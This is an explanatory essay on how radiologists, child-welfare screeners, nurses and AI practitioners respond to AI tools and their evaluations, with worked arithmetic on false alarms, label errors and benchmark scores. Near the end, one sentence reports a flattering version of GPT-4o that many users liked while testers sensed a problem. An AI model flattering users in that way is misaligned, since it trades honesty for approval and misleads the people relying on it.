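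In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study from Singapore, the tool was right in about 55 percent of its disagreements with senior specialists and 67 percent of those with junior trainees. However, about half the disagreements with specialists involved a cancer the specialist had missed, so the test images must have included far more cancers than ordinary screening does. In ordinary screening, a larger share of a tool's extra marks would be false.

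Hospitals could learn how often their radiologists should defer to an AI tool by recording disagreements and tracking the patients' outcomes. Many were not recording disagreements in 2022, when *Current practical experience with artificial intelligence in clinical radiology* reported a European survey. Of 185 radiologists who used AI for diagnosis, 44 percent said that discrepancies between the software and the radiologist were recorded, and 48 percent said they were not.

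### How do radiologists respond to newer tools?

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studies a tool that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, at a US hospital system that began introducing it in 2019. It covers 117,063 scans read by 389 radiologists, with about half of the scans from before the tool arrived. The tool moves suspicious scans to the front of the queue and marks the suspicious region on the key image with a coloured overlay, called a heat map.

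Radiologists rejected 30 percent of the tool's positive results in the first year and 12 percent by the second. When the tool found no clot, they disagreed in 2 to 3 percent of cases throughout.

Radiologists may have learned when the tool was reliable, or they may have stopped checking it carefully, and the study can't show which. Radiologists diagnosed a clot in about 10 percent of scans both before and after the tool arrived, and death rates hardly changed, so neither a large benefit nor a large harm is apparent. Lebovitz and colleagues could watch Dr. T change his mind, but this study's records contain only final diagnoses. A radiologist whose final report matches the tool may have changed their mind or agreed with it all along.

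Some radiologists rejected half of the tool's positive results and others almost none. By the fifth year, the median radiologist rejected none, which may partly reflect how few positive results each radiologist saw. A radiologist who reads five or six of these scans a month will see about seven positive results a year. With a 12 percent chance of rejecting each one, that radiologist would reject none in about 41 percent of years.

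Some patients had another scan within 30 days of a radiologist rejecting the tool's finding of a clot. In 65 percent of these cases, the radiologist and the tool agreed on the new scan that there was no clot, and in 31 percent they agreed that there was one. This suggests that many rejections were right, but the percentages imply a group of only about 26 patients, and some clots may have formed between the scans.

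A tool can also be designed to disagree less often. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on one such tool, studied at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Its "safety net" appears only when a radiologist has judged a mammogram normal and the tool rates it highly suspicious. It marks the suspicious region and prompts the radiologist to accept or reject the suggestion.

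The safety-net alert appeared in 2,233 of 260,739 examinations, or fewer than one in 100. Radiologists accepted it 1,077 times, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one diagnosis for every 11 alerts. The median reading time was 99 seconds for safety-net examinations and 30 seconds for those that the tool had not classified. If each alert added 69 seconds, the total was about 43 hours, or less than 13 minutes per cancer diagnosed. A radiologist has a much better reason to check an alert like this than a mark that appears on patient after patient.

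Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, so the second might have found some of the 204 cancers without the tool. The study also does not show how many of the 1,156 alerts that radiologists did not accept were for cancers. Overall, cancer detection was 17.6 percent higher with the tool, and recalls did not increase. Radiologists chose when to use the tool, so the study was not randomised, but the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups. Some of the researchers worked for the company that makes the tool.

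### Have marked regions and explanations changed the pattern?

The lung and breast tools in the 2019 fieldwork already marked regions, but radiologists used one tool and mostly ignored the other. A mark shows where to look but not why. The bone-age algorithm could have produced a saliency map of each X-ray, but the hospital had not installed that feature. For two radiologists who argued about the algorithm, a map might have shown whether it was using the wrist bones, but not whether its estimate was right.

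*Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong, 2026) reports interviews with 11 radiologists in Thailand who used chest X-ray tools every day. They liked heat maps and confidence levels. One said that they rechecked any spot the tool unexpectedly flagged, much as the lung radiologists had done in 2019. Another said they had learned what the tool often got wrong. The radiologists were describing their own habits, which nobody observed.

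In the blood-clot study, the typical radiologist moved the cursor over the marked image for 32 percent of the tool's alerts. Radiologists who did this for about a quarter of alerts accepted 91 percent of positive results, while those who did it rarely and those who did it most each accepted 81 percent. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that those who rarely hovered bypassed the tool, and that those who hovered most looked closely enough to find its mistakes. This is plausible, and it would mean that a mark can help a doctor reject a result as well as accept it. But hovering is a crude measure of attention because a radiologist can study the full scan instead.

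The brain-bleed tool also marked the scan, yet hardly anybody trusted it when it disagreed with them. Fewer than one in five respondents thought its false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, and many blamed these alarms on harmless calcium deposits or flaws in the image. About a third felt legally vulnerable when they overrode the tool, so a false alarm could worry them even after they had dismissed it. Some asked for more precise marks, which might help. In an experiment on over-reliance reported in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023), a box around the suspicious region made radiologists less likely to follow a wrong result.

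The frequency of false alarms seems to matter more than whether a tool marks the image. The German tool and the brain-bleed tool both marked the image, but the German radiologists received few alerts and accepted about half of them. This comparison can't prove the point, because the tasks differed and it sets survey answers about trust against recorded decisions.

How often a radiologist agrees with an AI tool is not enough to show how well they catch its errors. Nina Kottler, the chief medical AI officer at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told Knowable Magazine in 2026 that someone should talk with a radiologist who accepts 99 of 100 results from a tool that is 95 percent accurate. If the tool was wrong five times, that radiologist accepted at least four wrong results. But a radiologist who accepts exactly 95 could have rejected five correct results and accepted all five wrong ones, so a hospital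 judging radiologists by their agreement with the tool would also have to find out what happened to the patients.

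## When do professionals override a wrong output, and when do they follow it?

An override is a user's decision to act against a model's output. To learn whether overrides catch errors, researchers need cases where they know the output was wrong. They can seldom create such cases in real work, because it would be unethical to deliberately give child-protection staff false risk scores. However, a software fault in Pennsylvania accidentally gave staff such scores.

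Call screeners in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The first version used county records to estimate how likely a child was to be reported again and how likely the child was to be placed in foster care. It showed the higher of the two as a score from 1 to 20. If the foster-care score was 18 or more, the screen displayed a "mandatory" label, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

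For more than a year, faulty database queries returned zeros for some inputs, so some of the displayed scores were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores from corrected data and compared them with those the staff had seen. They excluded reports that the law required the county to investigate.

Staff clearly paid attention to the tool. They investigated about 45 percent of all cases before and after its introduction, but the share rose from 58 to 71 percent among cases that deserved a mandatory label.

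The screeners did not follow wrong scores blindly, though. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher, but about 30 percent of the others. The two shares would have been the same if the screeners had relied on the displayed score alone. After investigating, the county offered services in more than half of the underscored cases and 15 percent of the others, which suggests the screeners had good reasons for their choices.

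Staff were worse at correcting scores that were too high. Below the top of the scale, they investigated overscored cases about as often as correctly scored ones. When the tool wrongly displayed a mandatory label, they investigated 57 percent of the cases, compared with 66 percent of all cases with that label. Some of those families may have needed an investigation anyway, but the figures are also consistent with staff often following the tool when they should have overridden it.

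The study also doesn't show that people can sense when a model is wrong. The screeners had heard the caller's allegation and could look up the family's history in the county's database, which was still correct. A screener who saw five earlier reports there would have worried about the child whether or not the tool had counted them. Most of the scoring errors were small. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that these screeners had learned to make decisions before the tool existed. By 2021, at least four of the office's screeners had never done the job without it.

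### What the screeners knew

For *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors at the same office in July 2021. Many overrides depended on case details that the tool did not use. One family scored 20, but the screener wanted to close the report because the child was already in custody and an investigation would have been pointless.

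Another family had a score of 11, which the screener considered low. The screener still recommended an investigation because the report combined alleged drug use, young children, an earlier truancy case and serious dental problems. One or two of these alone would not have been enough.

Nine of the 13 staff also said that the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services and too low if they had little. Theories like this can help people notice errors, but they can also be wrong. According to a county document that Cheng and colleagues quote, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score for 45 percent of families. A screener who subtracted a few points for every family on benefits would have made some good scores worse.

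The county had told staff little about how the tool worked because it feared they would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. Staff experimented instead, and some left a relative out of the calculation, ran the tool, put the relative back and compared the scores.

Staff overrides also affected racial disparities. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) corrected the original figures after the county supplied better data. If the county had investigated every case scoring 15 or more and no others, it would have investigated 67.9 percent of Black children and 50.0 percent of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Staff using the tool investigated 50.2 and 43.1 percent, a gap of 7.1 points. The gap was 7.8 points before the county introduced the tool, so staff seem to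 have prevented the tool from widening the disparity rather than used it to narrow one.

A smaller gap doesn't prove that the overrides were correct. In the original analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than staff using it, but with the corrected data it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not say whether the tool alone or staff using it was better. Any such comparison is difficult because the decision to investigate affects the outcome used to judge it. An investigation can lead to a foster placement, which then counts as evidence that the investigation was justified.

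A randomised trial avoids much of this difficulty by measuring what happens to the children. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial of a similar tool in a Colorado county, where teams of about five people decided which families to investigate. Between November 2020 and March 2022, the teams could see the tool's scores only for randomly chosen families. The trial covered 4,681 children.

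Children whose scores were available had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. They also did better on a combined index of harm, although a difference that large would occur by chance about once in 22 trials if the tool had no effect. The teams investigated about as many families as before and did not investigate high-scoring children more often, so these improvements did not come from following the scores. Their notes suggest that the score led them to talk more about a family's structure and recent changes.

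Staff in Colorado had practised with examples of when to disregard the tool's score. A child with no history might have a low score, but the law required an investigation if a caller clearly alleged sexual abuse. The tool did not decide alone for any group of families, so Grimon and Mills estimated how well it would have done. They concluded that staff with the tool would probably do better than the tool alone.

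Teams could reasonably disagree with even the highest score, 20, which meant a 48 percent chance that the county would remove the child from home within two years. A score of 15 meant a 14 percent chance. The interface displayed these percentages, but the teams seem to have discussed only the score. Anyone who read 15 out of 20 as a 75 percent chance would have overestimated the risk more than fivefold.

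### Extra work in clinics

A nurse can't override a tool that gives no answer. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied a Google system in Thailand that checked retinal photographs for diabetic damage that can lead to blindness. They observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics, and visited regularly over eight months, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*.

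Nurses previously emailed most photographs to a specialist and waited a week or two for the results. The new system could answer almost at once, but it rejected more than a fifth of the images because they fell below a set quality. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans, whereas the nurses often worked in poor light and photographed dozens of patients an hour.

Patients whose photographs the system rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not take time off work. The nurses were especially frustrated when they thought a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye. Some spent time retaking or editing photographs to get them accepted. Retaking a dark photograph in better light is sensible, but editing is riskier because changing the brightness or contrast could hide a small sign of disease.

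The nurses may have been right about many of the rejected photographs, but Beede and colleagues found that nurses varied in how well they could read photographs. Most felt able to recognise disease but not to judge how severe it was. A clinic could have checked the nurses' judgement by sending a hundred rejected photographs to a specialist.

A clinic evaluating a system that can reject photographs should also count the rejections. If the system rejects 200 of 1,000 patients' photographs and gives the right answer for 95 percent of the other 800, only 760 patients, or 76 percent of the total, get a correct answer from it.

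*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a larger Thai study that ran from December 2018 to March 2020 and analysed 7,651 patients. The system was 94.7 percent accurate for sight-threatening disease. Nearly a third of patients received a referral, some because their photographs were unusable or their eyesight was poor. Specialists reread every image as a safety measure. This was a good way to catch errors during a study, but Thailand had only about 200 retinal specialists and could not have kept it up for all 4.5 million people with diabetes.

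At Duke University's hospital in North Carolina, a system called Sepsis Watch estimates a patient's chance of developing sepsis. Rapid-response nurses had to relay its warnings to emergency doctors without being able to explain them. Elish and Watkins found in *Repairing Innovation* that these nurses did most of the work of fitting the system into the hospital. They had to persuade higher-ranking doctors to pay attention to a risk score without seeming to tell them how to do their job. As an example of this work, *Disruption and Repair*, a Data & Society talk about the project, describes nurses using their knowledge of the team's schedules.

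Some doctors were indifferent or suspicious. The nurse Dina Sarro said in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* that when they asked why the system had flagged a patient, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm." A nurse in this position could examine the patient first and report a fever or falling blood pressure along with the score, giving the doctor a reason to act that doesn't depend on the algorithm.

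Elish and Watkins call this "repair" work and say that hospitals often overlook it. If so, another hospital might buy similar software, leave out the nurses and get much worse results. The evidence comes from one hospital, and an early account, Elish (2018), drew on about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation. Elish worked closely with the Duke team that built the system, which gave her good access, but an outsider might have asked harder questions about whether the tool was worth the effort.

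### When most alerts are false

Suppose that 7 percent of a hospital's patients develop sepsis. An alert system flags 33 percent of the patients who have it (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 83 percent of the others unflagged (its specificity). Of 1,000 patients, 70 have sepsis, and the system flags 23 of them. It also flags 17 percent of the other 930, which is 158 false alarms. The chance that a flagged patient has sepsis is therefore

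(0.07 × 0.33) / (0.07 × 0.33 + 0.93 × 0.17) = 13%.

A nurse who thinks most of these alerts are wrong is correct about the system, as were the engineers who learned to ignore most of their alarms. But dismissing every alert would include those for 23 patients with a condition that needs early treatment, and an alert still raises a patient's estimated risk of the condition from 7 to 13 percent.

A quick examination can help the nurse decide which alerts to dismiss. Suppose it is reassuring for 80 percent of the flagged patients without sepsis and 10 percent of those with it. The nurse can then dismiss 129 of the 181 alerts, though about two of the dismissed patients will have sepsis. About 40 percent of the remaining 52 patients have sepsis, so a doctor has much more reason to come quickly.

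This nurse is reasoning well in dismissing 71 percent of the alerts, even though two patients will be diagnosed late. A manager who saw only the dismissal rate might conclude that the nurse was ignoring the system. At five minutes each, the examinations would take about 15 hours for every 1,000 patients, so the hospital must provide the time. Without it, a nurse would have to either follow alerts that are mostly false or dismiss them without examining the patients.

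### Why do people follow wrong advice?

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to follow a machine's output despite evidence against it. De-Arteaga and colleagues, summarising earlier research, describe two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation, such as ordering an invasive test because of a false alarm. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when pilots rely on automated warnings instead of watching their instruments.

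Omission errors can cancel out a tool's benefits. The sepsis system in the example fails to flag 47 of the 70 patients with sepsis. Suppose staff without the system would have recognised 60 percent of the 70 in time, or 42 patients. With the system, they recognise all 23 flagged patients but watch the others less closely, and recognise only 40 percent of the remaining 47, or about 19. The total is still 42, so the hospital has paid for the software and dealt with 158 false alarms without recognising any more patients in time.

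De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise studies in which complex tasks and time pressure made over-reliance worse, while having to answer to other people for a decision reduced it. People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion. After watching a model repeat the same error, they may ignore the model even when they know it is more accurate than a person. Giving them some control over its output makes this less likely.

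The experiments on over-reliance seem to contradict the Pennsylvania findings, perhaps because their participants often have less information. In many laboratory studies, participants see only information that the model also has, so they may have no good way to tell when it is wrong. A call screener, by contrast, has listened to the caller, and a nurse can go and look at the patient. The experiments may therefore overstate how often experienced professionals follow bad advice in their usual work. They are probably a better guide to what happens when someone is rushed, new to the job or unable to see the original evidence.

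Even people with more evidence may correct errors in one direction more readily than in the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations that contained human errors. For violent offences, the judges were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient recommendations than mistakenly harsh ones. The Pennsylvania screeners were better at correcting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. They may have feared missing a child in danger more than troubling a family unnecessarily, although neither study tested people's motives.

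Language models could make independent checking harder. A screener who gets a risk score of 14 still has the family's file to read, but one who gets a written summary may read that instead. If a model's summary of a 40-page file omits one report of violence, it may still read well, and a social worker who has not opened the file has nothing to compare it with. Some developers already judge AI explanations by whether they sound plausible, which would not catch an omission like this. It is safer for the social worker to check the original records for the few facts that would change the decision, such as earlier injuries.

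Another safeguard is to form an opinion before seeing the output, as the radiologists using the lung, breast and bone-age tools did. Allegheny County's screeners also made a recommendation before running the tool, so they could at least notice when the score surprised them.

### Who has to answer for an override?

Allegheny County DHS (2024), the department that runs the screening tool, says its screeners always have discretion over how to use the score. In interviews, however, some staff said they sometimes followed a high score against their own judgement because managers reviewed how often they overrode the mandatory label. They also had to explain each of these overrides in writing, which they found tedious, and they doubted their comments would change anything.

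One screener said the score had never changed their recommendation, but researchers then watched the same person switch to recommending an investigation because the score was high. People may not know how much a tool influences them, so an organisation can't rely on asking them.

If an override takes ten minutes to justify and agreement takes none, busy staff have a reason to agree even when the tool is wrong. The county could instead ask for explanations of a random sample of decisions, including those that followed the score. Staff would then have some accountability for careless agreement as well as careless overrides.

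Patients may also agree less with clinicians who override an AI to recommend less testing. Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 US adults to imagine having a scan for lung cancer. Participants rated their agreement with the radiologist's advice on a six-point scale. The average was 4.55 when the radiologist and the AI agreed, 4.63 when the radiologist recommended more testing than the AI, and 4.01 when the radiologist recommended less.

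These people were reacting to an imaginary scan, and real patients who know their doctor may respond differently. But a radiologist who expects this reaction has a reason to order a test they consider unnecessary. The patient then has to go through the test even though the radiologist had recognised the alarm as false.

Sometimes the person who doubts an alert is not the one who decided to follow it. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure who was flagged for sepsis as she arrived at a Nevada hospital. Because of the flag, the charge nurse told another nurse, Adam Hart, to take her to a room immediately and start intravenous fluids. A nurse who disagreed with the software at that point would also have had to disagree with the colleague in charge.

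People can improve their overrides only if they find out which ones were right. A nurse may learn within days whether a patient had sepsis, but a child-welfare screener who closes a report may hear nothing unless somebody reports the family again. That silence could mean that the child is safe or that nobody has noticed the harm. Without this feedback, years of experience may make screeners more confident but no more accurate.

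The hospital in the sepsis example could record every dismissed alert and check the patient's diagnosis a few days later. If about two of every 129 dismissed alerts were correct, the nurses' quick examinations would be working as well as assumed. If ten were correct, the nurses would need to examine flagged patients more carefully before dismissing an alert.

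## Do practitioners trust the evaluations that vouched for the model?

Hospitals usually decide that an AI tool is worth trying because of an evaluation its developer ran. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, who also watched radiologists disagree with AI tools, studied how hospital managers make this decision in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021). They followed 23 managers at a major US hospital from January to November 2019. Most of the managers still read scans every day or week. During the study, they tried five tools with high reported accuracy, and none met their expectations.

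The managers looked first at AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a tool rates a randomly chosen scan with the disease as more suspicious than a randomly chosen scan without it. Random guessing would score 0.5.

A tool with a high AUC can still make many mistakes, though managers expected one with an AUC close to 1 to make almost none. The developers of a mammogram tool reported an AUC of 0.93. If five of 1,000 women have cancer, a tool with that AUC will on average rank about 70 healthy women above each woman with cancer.

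| Tool | Reported score | Developers' labels | Hospital's labels in its trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.989 | Average of three paediatric radiologists | Average of two paediatric radiologists |
| Brain-tumour outlines | 0.79, 0.91 and 0.84 for three regions | One of four experts, revised by a neuroradiologist | One senior neuroradiologist |
| Chest X-ray sorting | 0.85 to 0.97 for 14 conditions | Four radiologists | Two chest radiologists, by consensus |
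| Mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsies | Mostly one radiologist |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsy or one-year follow-up | Mostly one radiologist |

The brain-tumour figures measure how closely the tool's outline overlapped an expert's, because AUC does not suit that task.

### What went wrong with the bone-age tool?

An outside research group had built the bone-age tool, which was meant to save radiologists time. One manager, called Nadia in the study, pointed out that nobody had tested it outside the hospital where it was developed. She also wanted to know whether experienced paediatric radiologists or newly taught students had labelled its data.

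For the hospital's own trial, two senior radiologists independently estimated each child's bone age, and the average became the label. The tool often disagreed with these labels. Managers first wondered whether the tool had learned a different standard, since several textbooks and methods are in use. Then they began to question their own labels. "I have no idea how good we [experts] are," Nadia said. Radiologists can disagree about an X-ray, and the same radiologist may give it a different age on another day.

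Disagreement among experts limits how well any tool can score. Suppose each radiologist's estimate varies around the answer a large panel would give, with a standard deviation of six months. If the label is the average of two independent estimates, its standard deviation is 6/√2, or about 4.2 months. A tool that always gave the panel's answer would still differ from the label by more than four months in about a third of cases.

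The managers moved ahead with the tool anyway. They reasoned that their existing method was uncertain too, and that the tool might help them study and improve it. This is a fair reason to continue a trial, but not evidence that the tool is accurate. If radiologists' opinions are too unreliable to count against the tool, then the score of 0.989 is also unreliable, because it depends on those opinions.

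### Know-what and know-how

Lebovitz and colleagues explain the managers' disappointment by distinguishing know-what from know-how. Labels record know-what, the answer itself, such as "malignant" or "10 years and 1 month". They leave out know-how, the practice that produces a judgement, such as comparing a scan with older ones, considering the patient's history or ordering another test.

The breast ultrasound tool, for example, based its result on two cropped images, and a manager objected that it ignored important facts about the patient. In the study of the mammogram tool, radiologists judged each image without seeing the patient's earlier ones, so that they had the same information as the tool. Doing this with a real patient would be malpractice. The developers reported that their tool's AUC was 0.11 higher than radiologists'. If those radiologists worked under the same restriction, the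 figure does not show that the tool would outperform a radiologist doing the job properly.

Know-how explains less about why the tools performed badly in the hospital, because a tool can give the right answer without working as a radiologist does. One of the brain-tumour tool's outlines included half the patient's scalp, which is a mistake under any labelling standard. The managers noted that its developers had used pristine research images, so it may have failed on ordinary ones.

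The hospital's trials of the breast tools had a different weakness, because in most cases the hospital checked the tools' answers against one radiologist's opinion, whereas the developers had used biopsies or long-term follow-up. A poor result could therefore reflect the tool's errors or the radiologist's. Lebovitz and colleagues report the managers' reactions to the trials but not the scores, so readers also can't tell how far the tools fell short.

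The managers had no accuracy figure they trusted, so they considered the consequences of a mistake. They continued with three of the five tools. The chest tool only moved urgent X-rays up the queue, and a radiologist would still read every one, so the managers could tolerate some false alarms. One manager called the existing way of measuring brain tumours "horrible" and thought almost anything would be an improvement. The future of the two breast tools was less clear. The ultrasound tool slowed radiologists down because they had to draw two boxes around each suspicious area.

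The researchers later advised managers in other fields to examine a tool's labels too, in the MIT Sloan Management Review article *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*. It gives the example of a hiring model trained on records of "good" and "not good" candidates. If those labels came from past managers' opinions, a high score for the model would show that its ratings match those opinions, not that it picks people who do the job well.

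### How much can wrong labels distort a score?

Lebovitz and colleagues cite research estimating that diagnostic errors occur in 10 to 20 percent of cases. Suppose a test set has 1,000 scans, each labeled yes or no, and 850 of the labels are right. If a tool matches the labels on 950 scans, its developer reports 95 percent accuracy.

The tool disagrees with the label on 50 scans. If the label is right on all 50, the tool is wrong on those 50 and also on the 150 scans where it agreed with a wrong label. Its true accuracy is 80 percent. If the label is wrong on all 50, the tool is right on them, because a yes/no question has only one other answer. It is also right on the 850 scans with correct labels, so its true accuracy is 90 percent. In general,

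true accuracy = 80% + 2x,

where x is the percentage of all scans on which the tool disagrees with a wrong label, from 0 to 5. The reported 95 percent is impossible.

The tool's true accuracy could be nearer 80 or 90 percent, depending on the kind of label errors. If experts consistently mistake one harmless shadow for a tumour, a tool trained on their labels may learn the same mistake, which would put its accuracy near 80 percent. If the wrong labels are random slips, the tool may learn the general pattern and avoid many of them, which would bring its accuracy closer to 90 percent. If the tool's disagreements with the labels are unrelated to whether the labels are right, its accuracy is 81.5 percent.

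Wrong labels can also rank a worse tool above a better one. A tool that matches 85 percent of the same labels could be anywhere from 70 to 100 percent accurate, so it might be better than the one that matches 95 percent. If 98 percent of the labels were right, the tool that matches 95 percent would have to be between 93 and 97 percent accurate.

A hospital can narrow the range without confirming every label. It could obtain biopsy results or long-term follow-up for the 50 disagreements and a random 100 of the 950 agreements. The agreements need checking too, because the tool and the label can both be wrong. Suppose the tool is right on 30 of the disagreements and 88 of the sampled agreements. Its estimated accuracy is then (30 + 0.88 × 950) / 1,000, or about 87 percent, plus or minus six percentage points.

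### What do practitioners decide from a benchmark?

The scores that language model developers advertise usually come from public benchmarks. In *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States about how they used such scores. Eight worked in research, eight in product roles and three in policy.

All the participants used benchmarks to compare models, but a bad score influenced decisions more than a good one. One research engineer said a very poor result could be a "hammer blow" that ended a project. Another participant described colleagues going back to look for a mistake before a release because scores had fallen. A good score did not guarantee a release, and a participant from industry got "very nervous" when people proposed launching a product because of one.

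This is a sensible way to use an imperfect test. A model that fails simple questions about contracts is unlikely to help a law firm, but one that passes might still invent a clause when it reads a real contract.

Researchers were more willing to treat a higher score as success, partly because an academic paper that did not beat the benchmark might not get published. People who worked on products also had to know whether the better model was good enough. One engineer pointed out that a score of 70 to 80 percent on a legal benchmark means little without knowing what people score on it. If lawyers get 60 percent, the model may be doing very well.

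Participants were most satisfied when a benchmark closely resembled the job. Developers of speech recognition, for instance, use the word error rate:

(wrong words + missing words + added words) / words spoken.

Even this can leave out what a particular product needs. For *Zeno*, Cabrera, Fu and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 practitioners before designing a tool for evaluating models. One worked at a speech-training company that had to stop using Google's transcription service because, after an update, it no longer detected filler words such as "um". A benchmark that ignored filler words would not have revealed the problem.

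All 18 practitioners tried to raise their models' overall scores and also checked how the models handled real uses. Eleven made up their own inputs to look for failures, and ten built test sets for particular behaviours. One found that a text-analysis model did worse for some clients because it had not been trained on their kind of text, such as healthcare notes.

That practitioner's managers nevertheless often made decisions from one number, the F1 score:

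F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A model with 90 percent precision and 60 percent recall has an F1 of 0.72, and so does a model with those figures reversed. A client who can't risk missing a case would want the one with 90 percent recall.

Teams' own tests can also mislead them. An engineer who worked on a chatbot said the test set grew so large that progress became very hard under a rule that required fewer than five failures. If a model had a 99 percent chance of passing each test, independently of the others, it would satisfy the rule about 95 percent of the time with 200 tests but only about 3 percent of the time with 1,000. The team could have set a maximum failure rate instead, plus a short list of tests that every version must pass.

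Later interviews suggest that benchmark scores are still hard to use. Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026), in *From Values to Benchmarks*, interviewed 18 people working for the City of Amsterdam, including data scientists and policymakers. The interviewees struggled to relate a score to their own projects, and even technical staff did not know the main benchmarks. They also said raw scores would tempt them to pick the highest-scoring model, even if another worked equally well in practice and better fitted the city's values. The researchers therefore replaced scores for qualities such as factuality with ratings from 1 to 5.

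Converting scores to ratings makes a table easier to read, but somebody still has to choose the cutoff between a 3 and a 4. Two models with almost equal scores can receive different ratings.

Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer-science researchers and concluded that all eight distrusted public rankings of language models but used them as a rough guide. "Used" seems too strong, since five knew little or nothing about the rankings beforehand and only three described using them to narrow their options. Seven relied mainly on colleagues' recommendations, and seven relied heavily on trying the models themselves.

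### When personal trials favour a different model

People outside product teams do vibe checks too. For *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers recruited through social media, nearly all with technical backgrounds. Eighty-two percent had "vibe-tested" a model. Most tried tasks from their own work and compared answers from different models. When judging an answer, 92 percent cared about correctness, 59 percent about clarity and 41 percent about whether it suited the way they worked.

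When asked what benchmarks fail to measure well, 61 percent of those who answered chose a model's fit with their own work, 41 percent chose its style or personality, 34 percent chose its handling of vague requests, and 32 percent chose its consistency.

Eighty-six percent of respondents had at least once found a model much better or worse than its scores suggested. But someone who had tried 20 models would be counted after only one such surprise. When asked how closely their impressions generally matched benchmark results, half chose 5 or 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. This suggests that benchmarks are often a fair guide.

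The researchers then tested whether personal needs could change which model was preferred. They described four imaginary programmers and had a language model rewrite 100 basic coding problems to suit each programmer. Other language models judged the answers from that programmer's point of view. If only one answer was correct, it won. Otherwise, the judges compared qualities such as clarity. The table shows how often they preferred GPT-5.1 to GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model from the same company.

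| Imaginary user | Original problem | Neutral rewording | Personalised problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

Judges acting for a beginner preferred the smaller model, which wrote more like a tutor, to GPT-5.1, which often gave short solutions. That preference ended when the problem itself mentioned the user's needs, presumably because GPT-5.1 adapted. Neutral rewording made little difference, so rewording alone did not cause the change. A benchmark that gives every model the same question, without mentioning the user's needs, tests each model's default style, which a user may be able to change with one sentence.

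However, the rewriting sometimes changed more than the style. One problem asked for a function to check whether two numbers differ in a single binary digit. A version for the advanced developer added a type of processor, a memory limit and a 200-millisecond deadline. If a developer prefers a different model for that version, the reason may be that the task has changed.

There is also little evidence that people would share the preferences of the language models used as judges. Six graduate students checked a sample of comparisons and agreed with the models 89 percent of the time on the original problems. They agreed less often on the personalised ones, where the sample was too small to be conclusive. The experiment shows that a user's needs can change the result of an automated comparison, but not how often those needs would change a person's choice.

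### What formal tests do better

Personal trials are usually small. Suppose model A gives the better answer on 60 percent of somebody's tasks and model B on the other 40 percent. In a trial of ten random tasks, B will come out ahead about 17 percent of the time and tie with A about 20 percent of the time. With 100 tasks, B will come out ahead less than 2 percent of the time.

Vibe tests are also hard to repeat. About half the people in the vibe-testing survey improvised their prompts, and only 10 percent had a consistent set. If a model seems worse after an update, someone who has not kept the old prompts and answers can't tell whether the model changed or the new questions were harder. By contrast, a team can rerun the same benchmark after each change. One researcher told Hardy and colleagues that the job would be impossible without benchmarks.

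People who know which model they are using may also see what they expect. Informal judgements of the flattering version of GPT-4o conflicted, with OpenAI's testers sensing a problem but many users liking the model.

A user can avoid several of these problems with little effort. For example, an accountant could save 50 ordinary tasks, remove confidential details, run them through two models, and ask a colleague to hide the models' names and shuffle the answers. Ratings of usefulness and tone would still depend on the accountant's own judgment, but the accountant could repeat the comparison when a new model came out. The comparison would not reveal rare faults, and an accountant who could not spot a wrong tax rule would still favor a wrong answer that sounded confident.

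### Three complaints about evaluations

Practitioners may distrust an evaluation because they think it measures the wrong thing, measures the right thing badly, or gives a result that does not transfer to their workplace, and each complaint requires different evidence.

SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test of AI programming agents, has faced two of these complaints. It gives an agent a real problem from a public software project and runs automated tests on the agent's solution. Code that passes these tests can still be hard to maintain, so the benchmark may measure the wrong thing.

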